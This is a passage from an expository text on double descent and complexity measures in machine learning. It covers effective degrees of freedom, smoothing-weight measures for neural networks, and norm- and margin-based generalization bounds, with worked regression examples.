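These experiments show that the peak depends on how many directions the model fits, but not that the original regression curve is a mistake. With trees, Belkin and colleagues had to change their procedure at the switch. In regression, they could use the same procedure throughout, choosing the shortest coefficient vector among those with the lowest training error. Below p = n, only one vector has the lowest error, so that is the one chosen. Someone adding columns to a dataset can therefore follow the same procedure at every step and still get the peak.

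The peak can also be proved for Gaussian features, as the formulas for the noise-fitting example show. In such formulas, however, the prediction problem may change with p, as it does when the signal is spread over all p features. Bach (2023), in *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections*, keeps the prediction problem fixed, gives the regression a growing number of random combinations of the inputs, and proves that double descent still occurs. Xu and Hsu (2019) also obtained double descent by adding uncorrelated Gaussian features in order of decreasing variance, and identified conditions under which the lowest error lies beyond p = n.

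The peak-moving experiments are consistent with these theorems because they use a different method. Regression on 50 of 200 directions is different from minimum-norm regression on all 200 features. Dropping the weak directions is a form of regularization. A well-chosen ridge penalty also removes the peak, but this does not show that the unpenalized peak is unreal.

The second descent depends on the rule for choosing among models that fit the training data exactly. Sa-Couto, Ramos and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning*, tested this on 3,000 MNIST images with random features. They added a very weak penalty that pulled the coefficients toward a chosen point. When that point was zero, which favors small coefficients, they saw double descent. As they moved it away from zero, test error beyond the interpolation threshold rose, although the models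 fitted the training data equally well.

The decomposition changes how we should read the regression curve. The second descent is real, but it is not evidence that fitting more coefficients to the labels improves predictions, because the number of fitted coefficients has stopped growing by then. That number cannot replace p as a measure of complexity either, because it is 100 for both the model with 110 parameters and the far better one with 1,000. Curth and colleagues instead propose an effective number of parameters that depends on the inputs for which the model makes predictions.

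Allerbo and Schön replied directly in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, objecting that this effective number is so closely tied to test error that plotting test error against it could never produce double descent. By their own measure, which compares the features of different inputs, complexity keeps rising as random features or trees are added, and the second descent remains. The disagreement is partly about what complexity means, since Allerbo and Schön measure the model's capacity, while Curth and colleagues measure how strongly its predictions depend on individual labels.

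### The change of starting weights in neural networks

Curth and colleagues did not study neural networks, but Belkin and colleagues' network experiment on MNIST also contains a switch. At the threshold, they changed from reused to random starting weights and also changed the training schedule. They trained the smaller networks with a decreasing step size and stopped once a network classified every training image correctly, but they trained the larger ones with a fixed step size for 6,000 epochs.

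A network that inherits trained weights has in effect trained for much longer than one that starts from scratch, so it has more time to overfit. Sa-Couto and colleagues tested whether this alone could explain the curve, using 4,200 MNIST images. When they continued reusing weights past the threshold, test error kept getting worse, with no second descent. They also tried stopping the reuse at three different network sizes, and each time the second descent began at that size rather than at the threshold.

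Allerbo and Schön also suspected that the switch between kinds of parameter causes double descent, but their evidence is weaker because the switch coincided with the threshold in their repeat of the experiment. Separating the effects of the two requires moving the switch, as Sa-Couto and colleagues did.

But the switch cannot be the whole explanation. Belkin and colleagues also ran the MNIST experiment with random starting weights at every size, and they report that double descent was "still clearly discernible", although the results varied more from run to run. They don't describe a separate training schedule for this version, so the change in step size may still have affected it.

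The CIFAR experiment in which Allerbo and Schön still found double descent is cleaner because the training settings and random starting weights stayed the same at every network size. They trained networks with one hidden layer for 10,000 epochs to tell cats from dogs in 1,000 images, shrunk to 8 × 8 gray pixels, and averaged the results over ten runs. Test error also peaked in Nakkiran and colleagues' much larger networks, without any reuse of weights.

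Curth and colleagues leave open whether a growing network also mixes two kinds of parameter. With trees, the second kind is visible in the experimental procedure, and in regression the singular value decomposition isolates it. A network changes its features during training, so there is no fixed matrix to decompose, and widening the network may both add fitted directions and improve the existing ones.

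## Can effective degrees of freedom replace the parameter count?

Long before double descent, statisticians needed a measure of complexity that does not count parameters, because some of their methods have none. Nearest-neighbor regression, for example, predicts the average label of the k training examples closest to an input. Other methods, such as ridge regression, have parameters but use a penalty to keep them small. Effective degrees of freedom measure the complexity of all these methods on one scale, based on how strongly each fitted value depends on its own training label.

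### Efron's definition

Efron's measure takes the training inputs as fixed and imagines drawing the noise in the labels again and again:

df = (1/σ²) × [Cov(y₁, ŷ₁) + … + Cov(yₙ, ŷₙ)]

where yᵢ is the i-th training label and ŷᵢ is the fitted value at the same input. A fitted value that ignores its own label adds 0 to the total, and one that copies it adds 1. If a model predicts the average label everywhere, each label has a weight of 1/n in its own fitted value, so df is 1, which matches the model's single parameter. In nearest-neighbor regression, every training example is one of its own k nearest neighbors and has a weight of 1/k, so df is n/k. With 100 examples and k = 5, that is 20.

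The covariances determine the fixed-X gap. Janson, Fithian and Hastie (2017) give a short proof in *Effective Degrees of Freedom*. In the proof, μᵢ is the value of the true function at input i.

1. A new label at input i has fresh noise that played no part in the fit. Its expected squared distance from ŷᵢ is σ² plus the expected value of (ŷᵢ − μᵢ)².

2. The noise in the training label did influence the fit. The expected squared distance of that label from ŷᵢ is the same sum minus 2 Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ).

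3. Subtracting one from the other and averaging over the n examples gives fixed-X gap = 2σ²df/n.

The proof assumes nothing about the fitting method, so if we know df, we can put it in place of p in Mallows's Cp and get an unbiased estimate of fixed-X error for any method.

In ordinary least squares, df equals p. The fitted values are ŷ = Hy, with H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, and the diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ is the weight of label i in its own fitted value. Each covariance is therefore σ²Hᵢᵢ, and df is the sum of the diagonal entries, or trace, of H. Moving the first factor of a product to the end leaves the trace unchanged, so

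df = tr(X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ) = tr((XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX) = tr(I) = p

where I is the p × p identity matrix. The same argument covers every linear smoother, which is a method whose fitted values are ŷ = Ly for some matrix L that does not depend on the labels. Its degrees of freedom are tr(L).

Ridge regression is a linear smoother that minimizes the mean squared training error plus λ times the squared length of the coefficient vector. Let dⱼ be the mean square of the training inputs along their j-th principal direction. Ridge keeps a share dⱼ/(dⱼ + λ) of the least-squares fit along that direction, and df is the sum of these shares. Suppose a model has four features, and the mean squares are 9, 4, 1 and 0.25. With λ = 1 the shares are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, so the model has four parameters but only 2.4 degrees of freedom. It has 4 degrees of freedom without a penalty and about 0.9 with λ = 10.

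A model with very many parameters can have few effective degrees of freedom. If we fit the 1,000 features of the noise-fitting example by ridge regression with λ = 9.5, the large-sample formula from Patil and colleagues gives about 50 degrees of freedom. Sometimes the measure reduces to a simple count. The lasso penalizes the sum of the absolute coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero, and its degrees of freedom equal the expected number of nonzero coefficients.

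### Every interpolating model scores n

An interpolating model reproduces every training label, so each covariance is σ² and df is exactly n. In the noise-fitting example, the models with 110, 200 and 1,000 parameters all have df = 100, although their excess test errors are 11.1, 1.01 and 0.11. A function that passes through the 100 labels and oscillates wildly between them would also have df = 100. This value is correct for fixed-X error, because all these models make the same predictions at the training inputs. But as a measure of complexity for overparameterized models, df doesn't meet the requirement that a replacement distinguish between interpolating models.

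Even before interpolation, two models with the same effective degrees of freedom can have different gaps on new inputs. The ridge model with 1,000 features and least squares with 50 features both have about 50 degrees of freedom and a fixed-X gap of 1.0. On new inputs, however, the same large-sample formulas give a gap of 1.52 for least squares and only about 0.77 for ridge. The ridge model follows the noise at the training inputs as closely as the smaller model does, but its predictions elsewhere stay closer to zero.

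Efron's measure can still help to predict random-X error as long as some training error remains. A rule called generalized cross-validation estimates

test error ≈ training error / (1 − df/n)²

For the ridge model this is 0.256/0.25, or 1.03, which is correct. For least squares with 50 features it gives 2.00, and the exact value is 2.02. Patil and colleagues note that the rule becomes exact for ridge regression as n and p grow in proportion. At interpolation it becomes 0/0 and gives no estimate.

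### More degrees of freedom than observations

Janson and colleagues raise another objection, which does not involve interpolation. Suppose there are only two labels, each equal to 10,000 plus noise of variance 1. A method can use one parameter to fit either label but must predict zero for the other, so it minimizes training error by copying the larger label. In a simulation, Janson and colleagues found that this method has about 5,630 degrees of freedom. We might expect more than 1, because the method also chooses which label to fit, but fewer than 2, because a model with two parameters could copy both labels.

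The number is so large because a tiny change in the noise can make the fitted value for a label jump from about 10,000 to 0. The fitted value always jumps in the same direction as the noise, because the method is more likely to copy a label that happens to be larger. If both labels have mean A, the degrees of freedom are about 0.564A + 1, where 0.564 is the average of the larger of two standard Gaussian numbers. This gives 6.6 for A = 10 and 5,643 for A = 10,000. If both means are zero, the value is 1.64, as intuition suggests.

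Allowing the method to use both parameters reduces its degrees of freedom from thousands to 2, so a more flexible method can have fewer degrees of freedom. Janson and colleagues found the same reversal in a more ordinary regression with 50 observations and 15 features, where they chose the best subset of each size. Several of the smaller subsets had more than 15 degrees of freedom, while the full model had 15. They tried a few simulated datasets before finding one with such a marked effect, so the example shows that the reversal is possible but not that it is common.

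They also prove a result about any method that minimizes squared error over a closed set of possible fits. If the set is not convex, meaning that the average of two allowed fits is not always allowed, then for some true function the degrees of freedom grow without limit as the noise shrinks. If the set is convex, as it is for ridge regression and the lasso when they cap the size of the coefficients, the degrees of freedom cannot exceed the dimension of the set. They can still fall as the set grows.

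Efron's formula still gives the correct gap between the errors on old and new labels, which is about 5,600 in the two-label example. The errors themselves are about 50 million, because the method predicts zero for a label near 10,000, so the gap is about 0.01% of the error. The gap depends on the true function and the noise level, so it is a mistake to treat it as a property of the method alone. This mistake also matters for neural networks, because the possible fits of a network too small to interpolate generally do not form a convex set.

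### Measuring the weights at new inputs

To distinguish between interpolating models, a measure has to depend on what they do away from the training inputs. Curth and colleagues obtain one from the weights of a smoother. The prediction at an input x is s₁(x)y₁ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ, and if the weights do not depend on the labels, its variance is σ² times the squared length of the weight vector s(x). In least squares, the average of this squared length over the training inputs is p/n, so multiplying it by n gives back p. Curth and colleagues keep the multiplication but take the average over new inputs:

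effective parameters = n × average of ‖s(x)‖² over new inputs x

Nearest-neighbor regression has k weights of 1/k at every input, so its value on this measure is also n/k. For most methods, the values at training inputs and new inputs differ. When minimum-norm regression is past the interpolation threshold, its prediction at each training input puts a weight of 1 on that input's own label and 0 on all the others, so the value at the training inputs stays at n. At new inputs, the weights can be much smaller and can keep shrinking as p grows.

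Curth and colleagues computed both versions when they repeated Belkin and colleagues' tree, boosting and random-feature experiments on the task of distinguishing the digit 0 from other digits. In all three, the effective number of parameters at test inputs rose until the method of adding parameters changed, then fell. When they plotted test error against this number instead of the raw count, the points, including those from the second descent, lay on U-shaped curves. The measure is only approximate for trees and boosting, because these methods use the labels to choose their splits, which makes the weights depend on the labels.

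In least squares, the measure no longer equals p at new inputs. In the noise-fitting example, it is 102 with 50 features and 1,000 with 90, ten times the number of observations. It is close to p only when p is small compared with n. With 50 features and 10,000 observations, it is 50.3.

### Finding the equivalent least-squares model

Patil and colleagues restore the agreement by changing the scale. They observe that Efron's measure amounts to a comparison: a method has d degrees of freedom if its fixed-X gap equals that of least squares with d features. They keep the comparison but use the random-X gap. For least squares with d Gaussian features and a linear true function, this gap is σ²[d/n + d/(n − d − 1)], so the random-X degrees of freedom of any model are the number d that solves

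random-X gap / σ² = d/n + d/(n − d − 1)

The solution need not be a whole number. If x is the left-hand side, it is

d = ½ × [2n − 1 + nx − √((2n − 1 + nx)² − 4(n − 1)nx)]

The right-hand side of the matching equation grows from zero to infinity as d goes from 0 to n − 1. Every nonnegative gap therefore matches exactly one value of d, and no model can score above n − 1.

The measure has two versions. For the intrinsic version, we train and test the model on pure noise, so the gap measures only its tendency to overfit. For the emergent version, we use the actual labels, so the gap also includes any extra bias at new inputs compared with the training inputs. Patil and colleagues describe an earlier measure by Luan, Lee and Zhu as lying between Efron's and their own. It applies to linear smoothers and multiplies the random-X gap on noise by n/(2σ²), the same factor that Efron's theorem applies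 to the fixed-X gap.

The noise-fitting example gives these values:

| Parameters | Excess test error | Efron | Curth and colleagues | Luan and colleagues | Intrinsic random-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 50 | 102 | 76 | 50 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 90 | 1,000 | 545 | 90 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 100 | 1,111 | 606 | 91 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 100 | 101 | 101 | 58 |
| 1000 | 0.11 | 100 | 11 | 56 | 41 |

The labels contain no signal, so the emergent values equal the intrinsic ones. Only the intrinsic measure both agrees with p at the two smaller sizes and separates the three larger models. By this measure, the model with 1,000 parameters is simpler than least squares with 50.

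A score of 41 still looks high for a model whose predictions at new inputs are almost zero, but no interpolating linear smoother can score much lower. Such smoothers have zero training error, and their test error on noise is σ² plus the variance of their predictions, so the left-hand side of the matching equation is 1 plus the average of ‖s(x)‖², which is at least 1. For large n, let u = d/n. The lowest possible score then solves u + u/(1 − u) = 1, or u² − 3u + 1 = 0, whose solution below 1 is u = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.38. The minimum score is therefore about 0.38n, which is 38 in the example. As p grows without limit, the test error approaches the best possible value and the score approaches 38, while a model that always predicts zero has the same test error and scores 0. The scores differ because the measure uses the gap between test and training error, and the two models have different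 training errors. A score of 38 fairly describes how misleading the interpolating model's training error is, but not how badly the model predicts.

A model's emergent degrees of freedom increase when it misses part of the signal. If we add the signal from the earlier calculation, spread evenly over all features and as strong as the noise, the emergent value is 64 at p = 200 and 58 at p = 1000, while the intrinsic values are 58 and 41. The larger model's emergent value is 17 higher than its intrinsic one because the model misses 90% of the signal, and few people would call that complexity. Patil and colleagues prove that the emergent value is never below the intrinsic one for least squares, ridge regression and other linear smoothers that minimize a penalized squared error.

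In their experiments, adding trees to a random forest past the interpolation threshold lowered both versions but left Efron's measure unchanged. When they compared different methods on 200 examples from a linear model with 100 features, ridge regression predicted best but had many more emergent degrees of freedom than nearest-neighbor regression. The method with the fewest emergent degrees of freedom is therefore not always the best one to use.

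Estimating the emergent version requires a cross-validated estimate of test error and an estimate of the noise variance, which Patil and colleagues consider at least as hard to get as the test error. They suggest using the test error of the best available model as the noise estimate. The intrinsic version replaces the real labels with simulated noise, and it also requires an estimate of the noise variance unless the method is a linear smoother.

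### What these measures say about the learned function

The weights of a linear smoother do not depend on the labels, so Efron's measure, the intrinsic measure and Curth and colleagues' measure each give it the same score for every set of labels. For example, if 100 labels are all zero, least squares with 50 features returns the zero function, but the fit still has 50 degrees of freedom. Such scores lie between capacity and learned complexity. Unlike capacity, they depend on how a model is fitted, but they measure how strongly the fitting procedure responds to the labels, not how complex the resulting function is.

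The intrinsic measure of effective degrees of freedom is always computed by training the model on noise. It therefore gives only one value for the Inception network in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and cannot explain why the network's gaps with true and random labels are so different. The emergent measure would give two values, but only because it is calculated from those two gaps.

### Neural networks as smoothers

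A neural network has no fixed table of smoothing weights. In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar construct approximate ones from the record of a training run:

1. Write the trained network's prediction at x as its prediction before training plus the changes made by each training step. This sum is exact.

2. Replace each change with its linear approximation, which multiplies the step taken by each parameter by the current sensitivity of the prediction to that parameter, and adds up the results.

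3. With squared loss, the parameter steps are weighted sums of the differences between the labels and the current predictions. The current predictions came from earlier steps, so we can substitute those steps in turn until only the labels and the starting network remain.

The result is

prediction at x ≈ s₁(x)y₁ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ + c(x)

where c(x) is what remains of the starting network's predictions. Take a model with one parameter, w, that predicts wx. It starts at w = 0 and trains on a single example with input 1 and label y. If each step closes half of the remaining error, w is 0.5y after one step and 0.75y after two. The prediction at a new input x = 2 is then 1.5y, so the smoothing weight there is 1.5. This model is linear in w, which makes the approximation exact.

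For real networks, the accuracy of the approximation depends on the size of the training steps. Jeffares and colleagues tested it on a network with layers of 200 units, trained on 1,000 MNIST images to distinguish 3s from 5s. With small learning rates, the error was negligible and far lower than that of a single linear approximation around the starting weights. Adam takes larger steps than plain SGD and needed a lower learning rate for the approximation to be as accurate.

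They then used the weights to compute Curth and colleagues' effective number of parameters for one-hidden-layer networks trained to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Test error showed double descent as the networks became wider. The effective number of parameters kept rising with width at the training inputs, but at the test inputs it peaked near the interpolation threshold and then fell. Past the threshold, wider networks' predictions therefore depended more on individual training labels for the training images and less for new images.

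The measure also changed during single training runs that showed grokking, a late improvement in test performance. One group of earlier researchers had attributed grokking to weights that shrink late in training, but another had produced it while the weights were growing. Jeffares and colleagues repeated an experiment from each group, one on MNIST with unusually large starting weights and one on polynomial regression. In both, the effective numbers of parameters at the training and test inputs diverged as test error continued to fall. Changes to the setup that delayed the improvement also delayed the divergence. With ordinary starting weights on MNIST, the network reached a good solution after about 100 steps instead of 100,000, and its effective number of parameters was much lower.

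This is evidence of an association, which the size of the weights did not show consistently, but it does not establish a cause. Jeffares and colleagues had to turn the MNIST task into a two-class problem and lower the learning rate to keep the approximation accurate, and these changes made the grokking less pronounced. The measure also leaves out c(x), which matters in an experiment with large starting weights because the network begins with very large predictions and has to unlearn them.

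In the noise-fitting example, this omission can hide a large increase in test error. With 1,000 parameters, the random starting vector described earlier raises the excess test error from 0.11 to 9.11. Curth and colleagues' measure is 11 in both cases, because the starting vector only adds a term that does not depend on the labels, which leaves the smoothing weights unchanged. The intrinsic random-X measure, which uses the whole gap between training and test error on noise, rises from 41 to 89.

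The method has considerable practical limits. Deriving the weights requires squared loss, whereas most classifiers train with a different one. It also requires computing the sensitivities of every training and test prediction at every step, which Jeffares and colleagues expect to be infeasible for very large networks without further approximations. A network's features also depend on its labels, so the weights do too, and the squared length of s(x) is not exactly the variance of the prediction. The same dependence allows the score to differ between true and random labels, which cannot happen with a linear smoother.

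### Changing the labels and retraining

One can also measure a network's response to its labels without a linear approximation, by changing some labels and retraining. Grant and Wu (2022), in *Predicting Generalization with Degrees of Freedom in Neural Networks*, propose an efficiently computable measure inspired by generalized degrees of freedom, which extend Efron's idea by summing how much each fitted value moves when its own label changes. Their measure accounts for the whole training pipeline, and they report that it correlates with generalization in the double-descent regime. This correlation supports using the measure to rank models, but it does not provide a formula for the gap, which Efron's measure has.

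Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, estimate generalized degrees of freedom for small networks that predict yes-or-no outcomes. They flip a tenth of the labels and retrain the network, do the same with another tenth until they have flipped every label once, and repeat the procedure many times. They measure how much each example's fitted probability changes with its label, then add up the results. In the simulations below, the 200 labels were random and unrelated to the inputs, and the networks had one hidden layer and a penalty on the squared weights.

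| Inputs | Hidden units | Parameters | Degrees of freedom, weak penalty (0.01) | Degrees of freedom, stronger penalty (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 binary | 2 | 9 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 binary | 10 | 41 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 continuous | 10 | 41 | 39.1 | 6.6 |
| 8 continuous | 2 | 21 | 36.1 | 26.8 |
| 8 continuous | 10 | 101 | 178.4 | 116.4 |

Two binary inputs have only four possible combinations, so the network can produce at most four different fitted values, and extra hidden units make no difference. With two continuous inputs, the same 41-parameter network has about 39 degrees of freedom under the weak penalty and 7 under the stronger one. With eight continuous inputs, the degrees of freedom exceed the number of parameters, reaching 178 for a network with 101. This is probably because training adjusts the hidden features as well as their coefficients, which adds degrees of freedom much as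 searching over subsets of variables does in regression.

Zhou and Landsittel also compared random labels with learnable ones, generated by a network of the same form. With the learnable labels, the generalized degrees of freedom were usually higher, especially in flexible networks, and the gap between the log-likelihoods on training and held-out data was usually smaller. They regard the stability of generalized degrees of freedom as an advantage over measures that depend on held-out likelihood. But the result is discouraging for predicting generalization to new inputs, because the generalized degrees of freedom rose when the gap fell. Like Efron's measure, theirs describes the model's behavior at the training inputs.

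### The circularity objection

Allerbo and Schön direct their objection, that a measure built from test error cannot show double descent, at the measures of both Curth and colleagues and Patil and colleagues. For the first measure they prove an exact relation. If the training and test labels are all pure noise with variance σ², a linear smoother with m effective parameters has an expected test error of

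σ² × (1 + m/n)

The table for the noise-fitting example shows this directly, because the column for Curth and colleagues is the excess test error multiplied by 100, whatever the features are. Patil and colleagues start from the gap between test and training error, which equals the test error when the training error is zero.

The objection is strongest against the emergent version. An analyst has to estimate the test error on real labels before computing it, so it expresses a known gap as a number of parameters and cannot predict that gap. The other two measures do not need the test error. Curth and colleagues' measure requires new inputs but no test labels, and for a linear smoother it requires no training labels either, so we could calculate the value of 11 for the model with 1,000 parameters before collecting any labels. The intrinsic version uses only simulated noise.

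The exact relation also breaks down when there is something to learn. For a linear smoother, test error is then

σ² × (1 + m/n) + squared bias

and m does not determine the bias. With the evenly spread signal, the models with 50 and 200 parameters have almost the same effective number, 102 and 101, but their excess test errors are 1.02 and 1.51. Test error plotted against m could even show double descent if the bias rose and fell in the right places. Allerbo and Schön's "never" is therefore too strong, but they are right that both measures have the variance part of test error built into them.

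That weakens the folded curves as evidence. In minimum-norm regression, the peak at the interpolation threshold consists of variance. If the horizontal axis measures variance, the models at the peak move to the far right, whatever caused their variance, and the peak disappears. The main evidence that regression has two kinds of parameter is the experiments in which Curth and colleagues varied them separately, and the folded curves add little to it.

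The measure is more informative for neural networks than for regression, where formulas already show that the second descent comes from falling variance and a measure of variance can only confirm it. No such formula covers the networks trained to tell cats from dogs. Their test error could have fallen past the threshold because wider networks captured more of the signal, even if their predictions depended on individual training labels as much as before. Jeffares and colleagues found that this dependence did fall for new images, and they could measure it without using the test labels.

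## Do the size of the weights and the margin measure complexity better?

Degrees of freedom describe how a fitting method responds to its labels, so measuring them requires knowing the whole fitting procedure. The size of the trained weights is easier to measure because it depends only on the finished model. In *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, Bartlett (1998) proved that if a network has small weights and a small squared error on its training examples, its error on new examples depends on the size of the weights and not on how many there are. Earlier theory had suggested that the number of training examples should grow at least in proportion to the number of parameters, but neural networks often classified well with far fewer.

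The proof replaces the VC dimension with the fat-shattering dimension, which is defined similarly but counts only labelings in which every output clears a threshold by at least γ. Bartlett's earlier conference version, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, bounds this dimension for networks with one hidden layer. If the absolute values of the output weights sum to at most A, the dimension is at most about A²/γ² times the number of inputs, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound holds for a network with any number of hidden units, even if its VC dimension is infinite.

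### A bound without the number of parameters

The simplest case is a linear predictor, w·x, whose weight vector w has length at most B, on inputs of length at most R. Its Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can match random labels of ±1, is at most BR/√n. Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018), in *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*, give a short derivation:

1. Draw a random sign sᵢ for each input xᵢ and let v = s₁x₁ + … + sₙxₙ. The average product of sign and prediction is then w·v/n.

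2. The best match comes from the longest allowed w in the direction of v, which gives B‖v‖/n.

3. The squared length of v is the sum of the squared input lengths plus cross terms, sᵢsⱼxᵢ·xⱼ. The signs are independent, so the cross terms average to zero and the mean squared length is at most nR².

4. The mean length of v cannot exceed the square root of its mean squared length, which is at most R√n. Substituting this into step 2 gives

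Rademacher complexity ≤ BR/√n

With B = R = 1 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.01 whether there are ten features or ten billion. However, p can still affect the bound through R, because adding features increases the norm of the inputs unless we rescale them.

The bound is a theorem about a class, but we can also use it to assign a complexity to a single trained predictor by taking the class of all predictors whose norm is no larger than that of the trained one. B has to be fixed before seeing the data, but a standard argument covers all values of B at once by adding a small term to the bound. This is the kind of theorem that Sterkenburg and colleagues demanded of explanations based on simplicity, although it still relies on a class.

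### Why classification needs a margin

A linear classifier predicts +1 where w·x is positive and −1 where it is negative. Multiplying w by a positive constant scales every output but changes no prediction, so we could make the norm, and with it the bound, as small as we like without improving the classifier. The norm is therefore meaningful only relative to the size of the outputs.

The margin supplies the missing scale. With labels of ±1, it is the label times the output. Instead of counting mistakes, we can use a loss that is 1 when the margin is zero or negative and falls in a straight line to 0 as the margin rises to γ. This loss is never smaller than the count of mistakes, and its slope of 1/γ multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most 1/γ. With high probability,

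test error ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + 2BR/(γ√n) + a small term

Doubling the weights now doubles both B and γ, so the bound doesn't change. In the example with B = R = 1 and n = 10,000, a margin of 0.1 on all training examples gives a middle term of 0.2.

Bartlett obtained a margin from the squared error, since training toward targets of ±1 pushes outputs away from zero. If the mean squared error is 0.01, the output can have the wrong sign or be smaller than 0.5 in size on at most 4% of the training examples.

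Most modern classifiers are trained with the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the outputs for the correct classes grow. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, point out that once such a network classifies every training example correctly, further training drives its weights toward infinity. The final size of the weights then mostly reflects when training stopped, and comparing the weight norms of two networks is meaningless without their margins.

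### Test error against norm in regression

In regression, the labels fix the scale of the outputs, so we can use the norm without a margin. For some regression models, we can also calculate the test error itself, not just a bound on it. *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for linear regression and random features regression. It uses random matrix theory to find the values that the test error and the squared norm of the solution approach in large problems, then eliminates the number of parameters to get one as a function of the other.

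For minimum-norm regression on random features, plotting the error against the norm gives a curve quite different from double descent. As features are added below the interpolation threshold, the curve is U-shaped, and both error and norm become very large near the threshold. Past the threshold, adding features shrinks the norm, and the error falls with it along a straight line whose slope depends on the features and on n but not on p.

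The curve thus passes through the same norm twice, once on each side of the threshold. Wang and colleagues find that when the strength of the features follows a power law, the overparameterized model has lower error than the underparameterized one at the same norm, so the norm alone doesn't determine the error, even in this setting.

In linear regression with independent features of equal variance, they obtain a simple formula. Write N for the squared norm of the solution, S for the squared length of the true coefficient vector and σ² for the noise variance:

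excess test error = N − S for p below n

excess test error = √((N − S + σ²)² + 4Sσ²) − σ² for p above n

In the noise-fitting example, S is zero and both lines reduce to N, as in the earlier derivation. The norm therefore determines the excess test error exactly in this example. It also reflects the random starting vector, which Curth and colleagues' measure does not.

The agreement ends when the labels contain a signal. The table compares pure noise with the earlier evenly spread signal, with S = σ² = 1.

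| Parameters | Squared norm, noise only | Excess test error, noise only | Squared norm, with signal | Excess test error, with signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 2.02 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| 1000 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 1.01 |

With 1,000 parameters, the squared norm is only 0.21 but the excess test error is 1.01. The model recovers a tenth of the signal, which adds 0.10 to the squared norm, and misses the other nine tenths, which adds 0.90 to the error. Missing part of the signal makes the norm smaller and the error larger, so a small norm can mean either that the model has not fit the noise or that it has learned almost nothing.

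With a strong signal, even the direction of the relationship between the norm and the error can change. For S = 10 and σ² = 1, the values in one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the formula for p > n gives an error of 10 when the norm is close to zero. The error falls to 5.3 as the squared norm rises to 9, then increases.

The advantage of overparameterized models at equal norm isn't universal either. In the example with a signal, the model with 50 parameters has a squared norm of 2.02 and an excess error of 1.02, while a model with 171 parameters has almost the same squared norm, 2.01, but an excess error of 1.84. The formula shows that, for these features, the smaller model does better at equal norm whenever there is both signal and noise. Wang and colleagues describe the overparameterized model's advantage as consistent, but their linear formula limits it to cases such as random features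 with power-law strengths.

They also restate scaling laws, which describe how error changes as models and datasets grow, with the norm in place of the parameter count. They let the number of random features and the ridge penalty vary as powers of n, and find

test error ∝ n^a × N^b

The exponents a and b depend on how fast the number of features and the penalty change. In four of the five regimes, b is positive, so at a given n a larger norm goes with a higher error. In the fifth, b is negative, so a larger norm goes with a lower error. The usual scaling laws in model size have no such reversal, since error falls steadily as the model grows.

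As with Curth and colleagues' folded curves, the disappearance of double descent is only weak evidence for the norm, because the norm itself peaks at the threshold. The norm can, however, be computed without test data. Wang and colleagues prefer it to the effective number of parameters and to degrees of freedom, because those ignore the labels and so cannot reflect how well a model has captured the signal. But they state that they do not claim the norm is the best measure of capacity.

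The norm also disagrees with the parameter count in ordinary least squares. If we multiply every feature by 10, least squares makes the same predictions with coefficients a tenth as large, so the squared norm falls a hundredfold while p and the generalization gap stay the same. Including the length of the inputs, as the theorem does, removes this dependence on scale, but the resulting quantity can rank models wrongly. With R as the root-mean-square length of the inputs, BR/√n is 0.71 for the noise-fitting model with 50 parameters and 1.05 for the one with 1,000, yet the larger model has the smaller generalization gap (1.11 against 1.52). The plain norm ranks these two models correctly, but the theorem does not use it on its own.

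### Norms in deep networks

A deep network has one weight matrix per layer, and a bound has to combine their sizes. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved one of the best-known bounds of this kind. Apart from constants, logarithmic factors and a small term for unlucky samples, it is

test error ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + (R/√n) × C/γ

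where R is the root-mean-square length of the inputs and C is what they call the spectral complexity. For a network with L layers and weight matrices A₁ to A_L,

C = (‖A₁‖ × … × ‖A_L‖) × (r₁^(2/3) + … + r_L^(2/3))^(3/2)

Here ‖Aᵢ‖ is the spectral norm of layer i's weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The product of these norms is a Lipschitz constant for the network, a limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. The formula assumes that the operations between layers never increase distances. This is true of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero.

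The second factor corrects for how many directions the layers use. We find rᵢ by subtracting a reference matrix, chosen before training, from Aᵢ, adding up the lengths of the units' incoming weight vectors in the result, and dividing by ‖Aᵢ‖. The reference can be zero, or the identity matrix for networks such as ResNets, whose layers make small changes to their input. With a zero reference, rᵢ lies between 1 and the number of units in the layer. It is 1,000 for a layer of 1,000 units with perpendicular weight vectors of equal length, but only about 32 if the vectors are identical. The network's width appears explicitly only inside a logarithm, but it can also affect the bound through rᵢ.

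For a single layer with one output, r₁ is 1 and C is the length of the weight vector, so the expression reduces to BR/(γ√n), as in the linear case. Dividing C by the margin is essential. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that a bound with the margin but without the norms would be invalid, since scaling up the weights can make the margins as large as we like. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that the product of spectral norms cannot be removed from a bound of this type, because if the product is all we know about the networks in a class, their Rademacher complexity can be that large. They have no matching result for the second factor.

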